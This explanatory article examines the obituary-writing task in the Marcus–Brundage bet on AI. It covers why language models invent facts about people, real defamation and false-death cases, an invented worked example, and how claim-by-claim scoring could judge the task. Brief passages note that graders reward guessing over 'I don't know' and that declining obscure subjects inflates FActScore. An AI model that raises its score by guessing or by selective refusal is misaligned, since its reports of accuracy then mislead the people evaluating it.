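# Writing Biographies and Obituaries Without Hallucination: A Task in the Marcus–Brundage Bet on AI

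## The bet and its obituary task

On 30 December 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a public bet on how capable artificial intelligence would be by the end of 2027. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by then. Otherwise, Marcus wins. The third task is to write brief biographies and obituaries of the length and quality of those in the New York Times, without obvious hallucinations. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no source. The bet was still open in December 2026.

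Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University and co-founded an AI start-up that Uber later bought. Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI’s moral and technical shortcomings* calls him AI's loudest critic and adds that others would call him a denouncer or nitpicker. Brundage spent six years at OpenAI and left in October 2024 to work independently. His last post there was Senior Advisor for AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness. AGI loosely means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

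### Terms and stakes

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Besides writing biographies and obituaries without hallucination, the tasks are to follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, learn almost any new video game within hours, write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and turn mathematical proofs written in prose into a form a computer can check.

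Marcus and Brundage grouped the ten tasks into four that one might expect of an ordinary adult, two that call for a human expert, and four that push the most proficient people to their limits. They did not label each task, but the order of the list puts biographies and obituaries in the ordinary-adult group.

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will have broad discretion to decide the bet, and may consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges must assess whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost by the deadline. As a guide, Marcus and Brundage suggested about $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks of effort per task. A task can therefore count even if nobody has built a product for it, which could matter for obituaries because they are not an especially lucrative use of a language model. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, since people also need to have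 seen a film before they can write a good one, but ten completely separate systems would not satisfy the terms.

Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks if AI manages eight tasks, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. If *p* is the probability that AI manages eight tasks, Brundage breaks even when *p* × 2,000 = (1 − *p*) × 20,000, which gives *p* = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. On money alone, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%, and for Marcus if he thinks his own is slightly above 9%.

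That asymmetry explains why the two men later added a note to the post saying that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Each man has also pledged to donate his sum whoever wins, so $22,000 goes to charity in any case and only the choice of charity is at stake. The ratio still holds, because Brundage risks control over where his $20,000 goes to gain control over Marcus's $2,000. The post describes the bet's purpose as contributing to public discussion through concrete predictions. The 91% is probably best read as a rough signal of how sure Brundage was.

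The obituary task is one of ten in the bet, and it may not affect the result. Brundage can miss two tasks and still win, so if AI falls short on the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, he loses however good the obituaries are.

### How the task got its wording

The task began in an argument between Marcus and Elon Musk. In April 2024, Musk predicted in a live audio conversation on X that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus replied with an open letter in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. He had offered Musk a $1 million bet that this would not happen by the end of 2025, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, had raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not accept in the days that followed.

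Marcus then published a list of eleven things that ordinary people do and that he seriously doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025. The list included writing "engaging biographies and obituaries", between riding a mountain bike through a forest and cleaning an unfamiliar house. He followed these with three feats of the most skilled humans, the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel items. Marcus read Musk's forecast as a claim that AI would do any intellectual work a human can do, so a single failure would have refuted it. He accepted that AI might complete some items in time.

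Marcus and Brundage kept seven of the April items in the December bet. They dropped everything that involved physical action, because they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. To win against Brundage, Marcus needs three items to stay out of AI's reach, whereas he needed only one against Musk.

The obituary item kept its odd second half, "without obvious hallucinations that aren't grounded in reliable sources", and gained the word "brief". Marcus and Brundage later added an amendment in square brackets, labeled a clarification, that requires both biographies and obituaries to match those in the New York Times in length and quality. They didn't date it or explain it further. They must have added it after publishing the post, because a reader copied the task into the comments without the Times clause.

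That reader asked how a system could write an obituary without hallucinating and without using any sources. The question misreads the task, but the wording is confusing. Read literally, it forbids only hallucinations that lack a source, though all hallucinations lack one. The sensible reading is that a system may use sources and must not state things they do not support. The amendment deals with length and quality and does not clarify this wording, so there is little reason to think that the reader's question prompted it. By contrast, Marcus and Brundage said that they softened the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns.

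The amendment made the task harder. In April it was listed among things that ordinary people do. Most people can write a decent page about a grandparent, but few could write one that the Times would print. The task is still in the easy group, but it now has a professional standard, and the judges decide how strictly to apply that standard.

### Why Marcus chose a test of facts

Marcus did not explain the individual items on either list. His reasons come from his comments on language models before and after the bet. These models underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A month before the bet, in *chatgpt at age two*, Marcus revisited an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in which he had said that such systems "have no conception of truth" and only sometimes arrive at it. He also quoted a military expression to Freethink: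 "Frequently wrong, never in doubt."

*Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, which Marcus published in May 2025, after the bet, gives the fullest account of the problem. It compares a model's output to the party game Mad Libs, in which players fill in the blanks in a set sentence. A biography usually opens with the person's nationality, profession, and what they are known for. A model easily learns this pattern from millions of examples, then fills the blanks with words that tend to occur near the name, or near similar names. The sentence reads smoothly either way, but it is correct only when the most common association is also the true one.

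Marcus's example was the actor Harry Shearer, a voice in *The Simpsons* and the bass player in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*. Shearer had sent Marcus a short biography of him from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. It correctly connected him with both, but gave his *Spinal Tap* character's name as David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls. It also described him as British, though he was born and raised in Los Angeles, and linked him to *Jaws*, which Shearer told Marcus he had nothing to do with.

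The summary also left out Shearer's co-writing credit on *Spinal Tap*, his work for *Saturday Night Live*, his documentary about Hurricane Katrina, his radio shows, his Emmy and his wife, the singer Judith Owen. An obituary editor might mind the missing co-writing credit as much as the wrong nationality, but the bet's wording mentions only hallucinations, and omissions fall under its general demand for quality.

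Marcus attributes the error "British" to the many actors, comedians and musicians who are British, which makes the word common in text about people like Shearer. This is plausible, but he did not examine the model, and other causes are possible. The stronger part of his complaint, which does not depend on the cause, is that the system got facts wrong even though nearly all the correct ones were on Shearer's Wikipedia page, most of them on the first screen.

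In the better-known example, a reader in 2023 sent Marcus a text in which ChatGPT wrote that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. Marcus has no chicken and no pet of that name. He suspects that the model confused him with another Gary, Gary Oswalt, who illustrated the children's book *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Freethink treats this explanation as a guess and reports that the text originated when Tim Spalding asked ChatGPT to write a biography of Marcus and mention his pet.

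That detail weakens the example a little. The request assumed there was a pet, and a model trained to be helpful supplied one. A plain request for a biography might never have produced Henrietta. Still, a human obituary writer asked for a line about the pet would look for one and report finding no sign of it. Shearer's biography is the better evidence, since nothing in Marcus's account suggests a leading question.

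Freethink recounts a third case, closer to an obituary. In 2022 Galactica, a model from Meta, generated a statement that Elon Musk had died in a car collision on 18 March 2018. One guess is that it merged Musk with Walter Huang, a former Apple engineer who died in a Tesla in 2018. Musk's name appears near the word "Tesla" far more often than Huang's does.

Anecdotes like these show that errors happen but are little help in estimating how often. Marcus cited a 60-question benchmark for the frequency of errors. The models were given the relevant CNN articles, and their hallucination rates ranged from 15% to 60%. The test was small, and the models dated from early 2025.

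These cases suggest why a life story suits his argument. Almost every sentence in one contains a name, a date, a place or a job, and each is either right or wrong. A reader who checks will find a wrong birthplace however good the style is. Marcus doubted that more training would fix the problem. He wrote that language models lack a database of records and a "world model", an internal picture of how things are, and that they may never reliably check their output on their own. He favors hybrid systems that combine neural networks with the explicit logic of traditional programs.

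### Brundage's case for fast progress

Brundage published *Time's Up for AI Policy* shortly before the bet, on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. He wrote that AI better than humans in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain to be built and deployed in the next few years".

Brundage's argument starts with how companies trained large neural networks, which he describes as a great many adjustable knobs, to predict text from the internet. Learning to imitate that text turned out to teach the models grammar, facts, style, humor and some reasoning. In a second stage, a model attempts real tasks, gets feedback from people or other AI, and adjusts its knobs accordingly. Brundage argued that with enough trial and error, AI can outperform humans at any well-defined task. In his view, o3 came out of this line of thinking, and its results meant that superhuman coding and mathematics were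 arriving sooner than many had expected.

He then listed what was coming within months or a few years: much more of this trial-and-error training, models that operate computers, far bigger data centers, and AI that does a growing part of AI research. He thought none of it needed a new paradigm, only hard work by thousands of people. He did not expect ideas, chips or energy to run out unless there was a war or a catastrophe. He wrote that frontier companies had no secret insight and that the evidence was public, but he conceded that he had no "airtight argument". According to the bet, he is also unsure such a pace is ideal and wants "brakes".

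The essay does not mention biographies or hallucinations, so its relevance to the third task must be inferred. If trial and error can teach any well-defined skill, a model should be able to learn to keep to its sources, because a second reader can check a birth date against a document and reward the model for accuracy. It is harder to score whether the writing is "engaging". Brundage acknowledged that some tasks are easier than others to set up for this kind of training.

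Brundage and Marcus both cited o3. Brundage thought it showed how quickly trial and error could produce skill in code and mathematics. Five months later, Marcus observed that o3 hallucinated more than some of its predecessors. Both can be right, so their main disagreement is whether factual reliability follows from general ability, given time and training, or needs a different kind of system.

### What forecasters expected

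Most outsiders who estimated the odds of the bet favored Marcus. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* had Marcus at 83% and Brundage at 17% in January 2025, with 54 forecasters. The latest figure comes from Manifold, a site where users trade on the answers to questions. A market that Daniel Reeves created there put Brundage's chance at 25% in June 2026, with 120 traders. Because the two sites have different participants, the eight-point difference may not reflect a change in opinion. Both figures are far below the 91% chance that Brundage needs to break even.

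Much of that gap concerns the hardest tasks. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily, in remarks preserved on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Miles Brundage* page. Marcus's public statements sounded to Alexander like a claim that modern AI is mostly hype and does nothing resembling thought, whereas the bet is about Nobel-caliber discoveries and Pulitzer-quality books. Alexander did not blame Marcus for taking the best terms on offer. His complaint is much stronger for those tasks than for the obituaries, which test a claim Marcus had been making in public for years.

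Neither forecast covers the third task separately, but one commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post mentioned it specifically. The commenter used ChatGPT several times a day, was still shocked at how often it made things up, and doubted that AI would reach most of the ten goals. The commenter thought the obituaries and legal briefs might be exceptions if someone could build a layer around the model that caught its false statements before the user saw them.

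## Writing a life from online sources, and how errors get in

The layer this commenter had in mind would catch false statements after a model had written them, but most of the work of keeping them out comes earlier. Someone writing a life from online sources must first establish who the subject is and, for an obituary, that the person is dead. The writer then gathers sources and decides which to trust, builds a dated list of claims with a source for each, picks out what made the life notable, drafts the text and checks it against the sources. A language model can attempt all of these steps, and errors can enter at any of them.

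### Who the subject is, and whether they have died

*mimeo* (2026) describes a program that collects an expert's public work and turns it into instructions for AI agents. Before collecting anything, the program runs one web search and has a language model decide whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person, or the program stops if no user is present. That is also the right choice for an obituary, because mistaking the person's identity makes everything that follows unreliable.

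Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, tested whether language models keep people with the same name apart. They took 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, gave five models the passages that a search returned for each name, and asked for a biography based only on those passages. Four of the models, all small or early, tended to merge different people into one. The ChatGPT of the time did much better. One generated paragraph gave the explorer John Hemming a second John Hemming's school and a third's physics degree from Oxford. Such an error is hard to see because the prose is smooth and every statement is true of some John Hemming, so a checker who takes the statements one at a time will pass them all.

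Newer systems still confuse one person with another. In December 2025, a Google AI summary described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender, and a First Nation near Halifax cancelled his concert. MacIsaac told the Canadian Press that the false material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). He later sued Google, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

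AI can also report that a living person has died by confusing them with a namesake. Google's AI summary showed the humor columnist Dave Barry's photograph and correctly mentioned his Pulitzer Prize, but stated that he had died in November 2024. When Barry sent a correction, the summary replaced his career with that of a late political activist of the same name, as PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead* recounts. For TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?*, a writer put the question to five other AI search tools, and all five answered correctly, so the information on the web did not cause the error.

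Newspapers traditionally got the basic facts from the family through the funeral home (Poynter, 2003). A system that works only online has no such contact. The nearest substitute is a dated death notice whose age, town and occupation all match the subject's.

### Finding sources and deciding which to trust

The program in *mimeo* next runs eight searches at once, covering essays, talks, interviews, podcasts, frameworks, books, papers and archives. It removes duplicates, and if more than 25 sources remain, a language model scores each for how central it is to the person's public record. But centrality is a poor guide to reliability. A fan site that covers a whole career may give the wrong date for an event that a one-line court record dates correctly.

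The wording of a search also matters. For *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (2022), researchers generated articles section by section and scored them on how much their wording overlapped with the real ones. Searching by name alone gave a score of 19.6. Adding the person's occupation raised it only to 19.8, but adding the section heading, such as "Work", raised it to 21.4. Searching separately for each part of a life seems to find better material than searching once for the person.

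The best-known botched obituary shows how bad sources spread. In 2023 Microsoft's news site MSN announced the death of a former basketball player under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". The article said Hunter had "performed in 67 video games". Windows Central's *Microsoft News (MSN) published a garbled AI-generated article* reported that it came from a sports site called Race Track. Many readers blamed AI, but the journalism professor Charles Seife disagreed in Scientific American's *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage*. Seife found an ordinary obituary with the same sentences and concluded that the garbled version was probably the work of an "article spinner", old software that disguises copied text by swapping in synonyms, such as "useless" for "dead" and "video games" for "games".

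So the MSN obituary is weak evidence about language models. Seife got better evidence when he asked ChatGPT for an obituary of Hunter. The prose was clean and bland, and it credited Hunter with founding a charity, the Brandon Hunter Foundation. Seife could find no record of such a charity. The only web page he found that mentioned it was another obituary, written in garbled English on what looked like a junk news site. A system that searched for support for ChatGPT's claim could have found that page and kept the claim, and the error would then have looked like a well-sourced fact. The remedy is to trace a claim to someone in a position to know, which for a charity means the official registers.

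### From sources to a list of claims

The writer now breaks the sources into single statements, each with a date and a link. Language models do this quickly, but a sentence can lose its meaning out of context. If an article reads "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891" and the next sentence begins "There she", the second sentence alone doesn't identify the person or the place. The instructions to the model in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) therefore require it to replace such words with the names they stand for, and to leave a partial name unchanged if the context doesn't supply the full one. Errors in this step attach real events to the wrong person or year. For example, "last year" in an article from 1998 can become 2025 instead of 1997.

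Putting the list in date order also helps catch namesakes, since a doctorate at age twelve, or full-time jobs in two distant cities at the same time, suggests that the list combines two people's lives.

Choosing what made the life notable is more a matter of judgment. A Times obituary writer told Vice, in *It's Easy to Die but Not Easy to Get Your Obituary*, that an obituary needs lively writing and "above all it had damn well better be accurate". The same writer complained about small-town papers that reprint the family's press release, with stock phrases such as "He died doing what he loved." ChatGPT used a similar phrase in its obituary of Hunter, writing that his personality had "left an indelible mark on the game". No fact-checker can refute that sentence, but readers learn nothing about Hunter from it. A system that chooses badly will produce either this sort of praise or a chronological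 list of jobs.

### Why models invent facts about people

A gap in the list is a risk during drafting, because a model can fill it with something plausible. This tendency starts in the first stage of training, which produces a "base model" that has only learned to imitate text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that a base model will make errors about some facts even if its training text contains no errors.

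The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. Einstein's appears in the training text many times, while another person's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Suppose that the text contains *N* statements of birthdays, and let *s* be the share that concern people whose birthday appears exactly once. Let *E* be the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

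error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model gives its high-probability answers and how often those answers occur in the training text. The first stage of training tends to make this gap small.

If 20 million out of 100 million statements concern people who appear once, *s* is 20%, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points, and the third subtracts about 1.5. When δ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With a million statements and the same *s*, the third term subtracts almost 12 points, and the lower bound on the error rate drops below 8%.

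Facts that appear only once in a model's training data matter, even though the model could memorize them, because they indicate how much is missing. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, if a fifth of the statements in the data concern people who appear once, then about a fifth of any further statements would concern people who have not appeared at all, and the model can only guess about them.

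The result assumes that each fact has one correct answer, chosen at random, and can be written in only one way, and that questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect messier conditions to produce more errors. An earlier version of the bound, from 2024, needed an extra assumption to handle large bodies of text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

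None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated in the sense above. Kalai and colleagues say the problem persists partly because of how models are graded. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. This scheme is closer to an obituary editor's preferences, because readers rarely miss an absent birthday but a wrong one needs a correction.

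Further training teaches models to decline, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this can fail. In a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found a circuit that is on by default and makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. When the model was asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, activity that represents familiar people and things suppressed this circuit, and the model answered. When it was asked about an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stayed on and the model declined. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" activity, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

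The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognizes a name but has little other information about the person. The model stops refusing and produces something plausible. This probably applies to many obituary subjects, such as a session musician or a state senator whose name appears often but with little about their life. The evidence comes from short prompts to one older model, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

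The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, fits this explanation less well, because he was a private person. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it said he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. This was false, but the number and sex of his children and his home town were correct, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* noted that it was unclear how the model got the true details. These details make the story more dangerous, because a reader who recognizes the town and the family has a reason to believe the rest.

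### What search repairs and what it leaves

noyb reported that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began to search the web when users asked about a person. Search supplies facts that training did not, and it gives a checker something to compare the draft with. But it can still return pages about namesakes or from junk sites, as happened with MacIsaac and the Hunter foundation. Even with search, a model can go beyond a good source. It may turn "left the company in May, after the merger" into "left because of the merger", or add rain to a funeral because it often rains at funerals in books. These changes often improve the prose, so an editor reading for style may welcome them.

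Invented quotations are the most serious of these additions, because they attribute to real people things they never said. In May 2026, the New York Times reported that Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth, *The Future of Truth*, contained quotations made up by AI. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, counted 26 that did not hold up, including one from the journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it. He had used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and believes that it "fixed" some quotations in the process. The book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but while editors caught clumsy errors, such as dead links, they missed some that read well.

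This account comes from an author defending his work, but it suggests a practical rule. The final check of quotations has to come after the last edit, since polishing can alter words that were correct earlier. The Times itself made a similar mistake when it printed an AI-written summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*).

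Quotations are the easiest claims to check. A simple program can search the source for the exact words, without a language model. A match proves only that the source contains the words, so the source must still be reliable. Paraphrases are harder to check because someone must judge whether the source supports them.

### A worked example

The following subject, places and sources are all invented. The task is an obituary of Nora Tellwright, a map designer. A search returns four sources:

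- **A, funeral home notice, March 4, 2026:** "Nora Tellwright, 81, of Port Ansley, died on March 2. Her daughter, Jean, survives her."
- **B, profile in the *Port Ansley Courier*, 1998:** "Tellwright joined the transit authority in 1971 and drew its first color-coded bus map in 1974. 'I just wanted my mother to find the hospital,' she told the Courier."
- **C, university web page:** "Nora Tellwright (born 1940) completed a doctorate in geology in 1969."
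- **D, unsigned tribute site, March 5, 2026:** "Tellwright started a foundation for young designers."

A model writes this draft:

> Nora Tellwright, a geologist turned designer whose bus map transformed Port Ansley, died peacefully at her home on March 2. She was 81. Born in 1945, she joined the transit authority in 1971 after her mother got lost on the way to the hospital. "A good map is an act of kindness," she liked to say. She later started a foundation for young designers.

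| Claim in the draft | What the sources support | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Died on March 2, aged 81 | A gives both facts | Keep |
| "Peacefully at her home" | Nothing; A gives only her town | Cut the added color |
| A geologist | C, but someone born in 1940 would have been at least 85 | Cut the namesake's degree |
| Her map "transformed" the town | B shows only that it was the authority's first color-coded bus map | State that fact |
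| Born in 1945 | Her age fits a birth between March 3, 1944 and March 2, 1945 | Give her age only |
| Joined in 1971 | B | Keep |
| Joined because her mother got lost | B gives a reason for the map, and nobody gets lost in it | Cut the inference |
| "A good map is an act of kindness" | Nothing | Use the quotation in B |
| Started a foundation | Only D, which is unsigned | Cut unless a charity register confirms it |

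The corrected version reads:

> Nora Tellwright, who drew the Port Ansley transit authority's first color-coded bus map, died on March 2. She was 81. Ms. Tellwright joined the authority in 1971 and drew the map three years later. "I just wanted my mother to find the hospital," she told the Port Ansley Courier in 1998. Her daughter, Jean, survives her.

Every statement now has a source, and the true quotation is better than the invented one. The paragraph still falls short of what the Times would print because it lacks a cause of death. An obituary writer told The Paris Review that reporting the cause is an obligation, even when it carries a stigma. None of the four sources gives the cause, so a reporter would telephone Jean to ask.

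## How to judge whether a system passes

The judges of the bet will have to check texts about real people against a great many web pages, rather than four short sources about an invented map designer. Their instructions are a single sentence, which calls for "engaging brief biographies and obituaries" of New York Times length and quality, "without obvious hallucinations that aren't grounded in reliable sources". Even after they resolve the double negative, the judges have to decide how to interpret almost every phrase.

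### What the words require

Whether an error is "obvious" depends on the reader. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) collects mistakes from biographies written by the AI search engine Perplexity. One biography said Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25, 2023. The paper came out that May, so anyone reading it then could see that the date was wrong. Another biography said the baseball player Eric Hacker had been the International League's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been its Pitcher of the Week. Few people outside Hacker's family would notice that mistake.

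An error counts as obvious if a competent editor would notice it on reading or find it with a quick search. This standard comes from *Wrong, Wrong, Wrong, Wrong, Wrong, Wrong* (2009), a Columbia Journalism Review column that criticized a Times writer for mistakes that about a minute of searching would have caught. It is better than a lay reader's standard, which is too lenient because it rewards a system for being plausible, and a family's standard, which is too strict because families also object to things that are true.

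The choice of "reliable sources" can change how a system scores. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked the same biography claims against the web and against Wikipedia, and found that Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Two methods of training models to be more factual scored lower than the untreated model when checked against the web, but higher when checked against Wikipedia. A judge who trusted only Wikipedia would count many true statements as hallucinations, while one who accepted any web page would also be relying on junk sites.

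Sources also disagree. Marcus and Brundage's post includes an exchange in which a reader asked about films with ambiguous plots. Marcus replied that he would accept "hard to say" followed by the considerations on each side, though he added that he is not a judge. By the same reasoning, an obituary that gives two possible birth years and explains why should not fail.

"Engaging" is the vaguest word, and experiments with literary prose suggest that the result depends on who is judging. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing who or what had written them. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred the human excerpts by a factor of six to eight, but the general readers thought the AI excerpts were better written. The general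 readers also barely agreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.08 for writing quality, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that the trained readers' preference reversed after developers fine-tuned a model on one author's books, and both groups then preferred the AI's writing. The bet allows some tailoring, so a developer could presumably do the same with old Times obituaries. However, neither experiment required the prose to be true, and writing is easier when the writer is free to invent.

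For length, 1,000 words is a fair target, because the bet asks for "brief" texts and Margalit Fox, then a Times obituary writer, treated that length as typical when talking to Vice. The paper's obituaries run from several hundred words to many thousands. The same standard can cover biographies, because a Times obituary is mostly about the life. Sam Roberts, who has written some 1,600 of them, called them "mini-biographies" in the August 2026 interview *Sam Roberts and Geoff Bennett discuss the art of obituary writing*.

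Quality includes craft, which a system could lack even if it met every factual requirement. By convention, an obituary gives the subject's age in a short second sentence. In *The Dead Beat* (2023), Martin, a former Times obituary writer, recalls writing that sentence for Selma Koch, who sold lingerie on Broadway and could judge a bra size at a glance: "She was 95 and a 34B." The line is accurate, brief and funny, and Koch's son loved it.

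### Human help and interviews

Marcus and Brundage require "little or no human involvement" for the books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries, but not for the obituaries. Taken literally, their wording would allow a human fact-checker. They suggested 10 person-weeks per task, which is 400 hours at 40 hours a week. Spread over 20 obituaries, that would allow 20 hours of checking for each, while Fox and her colleagues usually had a day to report and write one.

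If people could correct the text, almost any fluent model would pass, and the judges would be testing the human checker's work. To keep the task meaningful, it should be read as letting people set up the system, pick the subject and hand over documents, but not correct the text. A second AI that checks the first should be allowed because it is part of the system.

Interviews are harder to rule on because the bet requires reliable sources but doesn't require them to be online. According to Boston University's *The Dead Beat* (2022), Glenn Rifkin, a freelance obituary writer for the Times, contacts family and colleagues, finds an expert who can explain the subject's influence, and sometimes interviews the subject in advance. The last step before publication is to confirm the death, since reports can be wrong; Martin once called the family of a man reported dead, and the man answered.

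A system limited to the web could write an obituary that, like Nora Tellwright's, contains no hallucinations and still falls short of the Times's standard. Judges could let the system make calls or send emails, but then they would also be testing whether grieving relatives will talk to a machine. It seems fairer to give the system and a human writer the same interview notes.

### How accurate human writers are

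An AI system would fail the task if it produced the Times piece that CJR criticized, an appraisal of the news anchor Walter Cronkite published after his death in July 2009. The paper's correction listed seven errors. The appraisal gave the wrong dates for Martin Luther King's assassination and the first moon landing, said Cronkite was on the beaches on D-Day when he had covered the landing from a warplane, and misspelled the name of the satellite Telstar. It also misdated his program's rise in the ratings, named a correspondent who had left CBS before Cronkite became anchor, and, because of an editing error, got the name of his old news agency wrong.

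Two days before Cronkite died, his son emailed the Times's public editor to warn that CBS had found mistakes in its own obituary material and to suggest a second check. Martin, who had written the news obituary years ahead, called the son to go over spellings and the cause of death. But nobody forwarded the email to the culture department, which was responsible for the appraisal, according to Barrett (2009) in *NYT's Stanley to "Again Get Special Editing Attention"*. Barrett puts the final count at eight errors.

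A baseline requires more than one notorious article, and the best figures come from Scott Maier's study of 14 American newspapers. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) compares them with later European results. Maier sent articles to people named in them and asked them to mark any errors. Of the 3,287 who replied, 48% found at least one factual error. Including statements that were technically correct but misleading raises the share to 61%, according to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl.

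Those numbers call for some caution because Maier did the research in 2002 and 2003, as the journalism review AJR notes, and the Times was not among the 14 papers. People who appear in a story are also not neutral judges of its accuracy, and earlier studies found that reporters often disputed the alleged errors. But researchers in Ireland who checked 54 newspaper items themselves found only 25 without an error, so touchy sources are not the only reason for the high rate.

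The types of error are more useful for the bet than the total. Misquotation was the most common, in 21% of the American stories. Wrong names appeared in 3.4%, wrong dates in 2.2% and wrong ages in 1.4%, so at most 7% of stories had any of the three. An obituary contains more names and dates than most news stories, which leaves more room for these errors. Still, human journalists usually avoid the kind of basic factual error that Google's summary made about Harry Shearer.

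Judges should have the same checkers examine both the AI obituaries and the Times obituaries, rather than use published corrections as the human error rate. A later study by Maier found that newspapers left almost 98% of errors uncorrected, according to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007). Comparing the errors checkers find in AI obituaries with the corrections the Times prints would therefore make humans look far more accurate than they are.

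### Scoring a text claim by claim

The usual method for such checking is FActScore, which Min and colleagues developed using biographies, because these are full of specific statements that a checker can verify. They asked models to "Tell me a bio of" 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model split each answer into short statements with one piece of information each, and human annotators revised the list. Other annotators then looked for each statement in Wikipedia. The score of a text is

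factual precision = claims the source supports / all claims in the text

and a model's score is the average over the texts it agrees to write. If 57 of a biography's 60 claims have support, its factual precision is 95%. The method measures support by a chosen source, not truth as such, and gives every claim the same weight. It also ignores refusals, so a system can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. In the bet, a refusal should normally count as a failure.

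Human checking cost $4 for a text of 110 to 155 words, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a program retrieves relevant passages from Wikipedia and a language model labels each claim true or false. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score. That is accurate enough to rank models but not to decide the bet, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. When ChatGPT did the labeling, most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported claims, and one such mistake can make a failing obituary pass.

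Even a perfect checker would miss important omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Fox remembered a colleague telling a politician's family that the obituary had to mention his four months in jail. An obituary that left out the jail term could still score 100%.

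Emphasis and order can also mislead. Suppose a senator returned a donation and prosecutors later charged the donor. If an obituary mentions the charges first and gives no dates, both statements are true, but the senator seems to have returned the money because of the charges. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents a set of such texts, made from summaries of TV episodes and books, in which each claim is correct but the story is distorted. Chiang and Lee showed the same problem in biographies that merge people who share a name.

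Dull and repetitive writing can raise the score. One model's biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers stated twice, in almost the same words, that she was a community leader, then added that she was an activist. The checker in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* counted each statement as a separate success.

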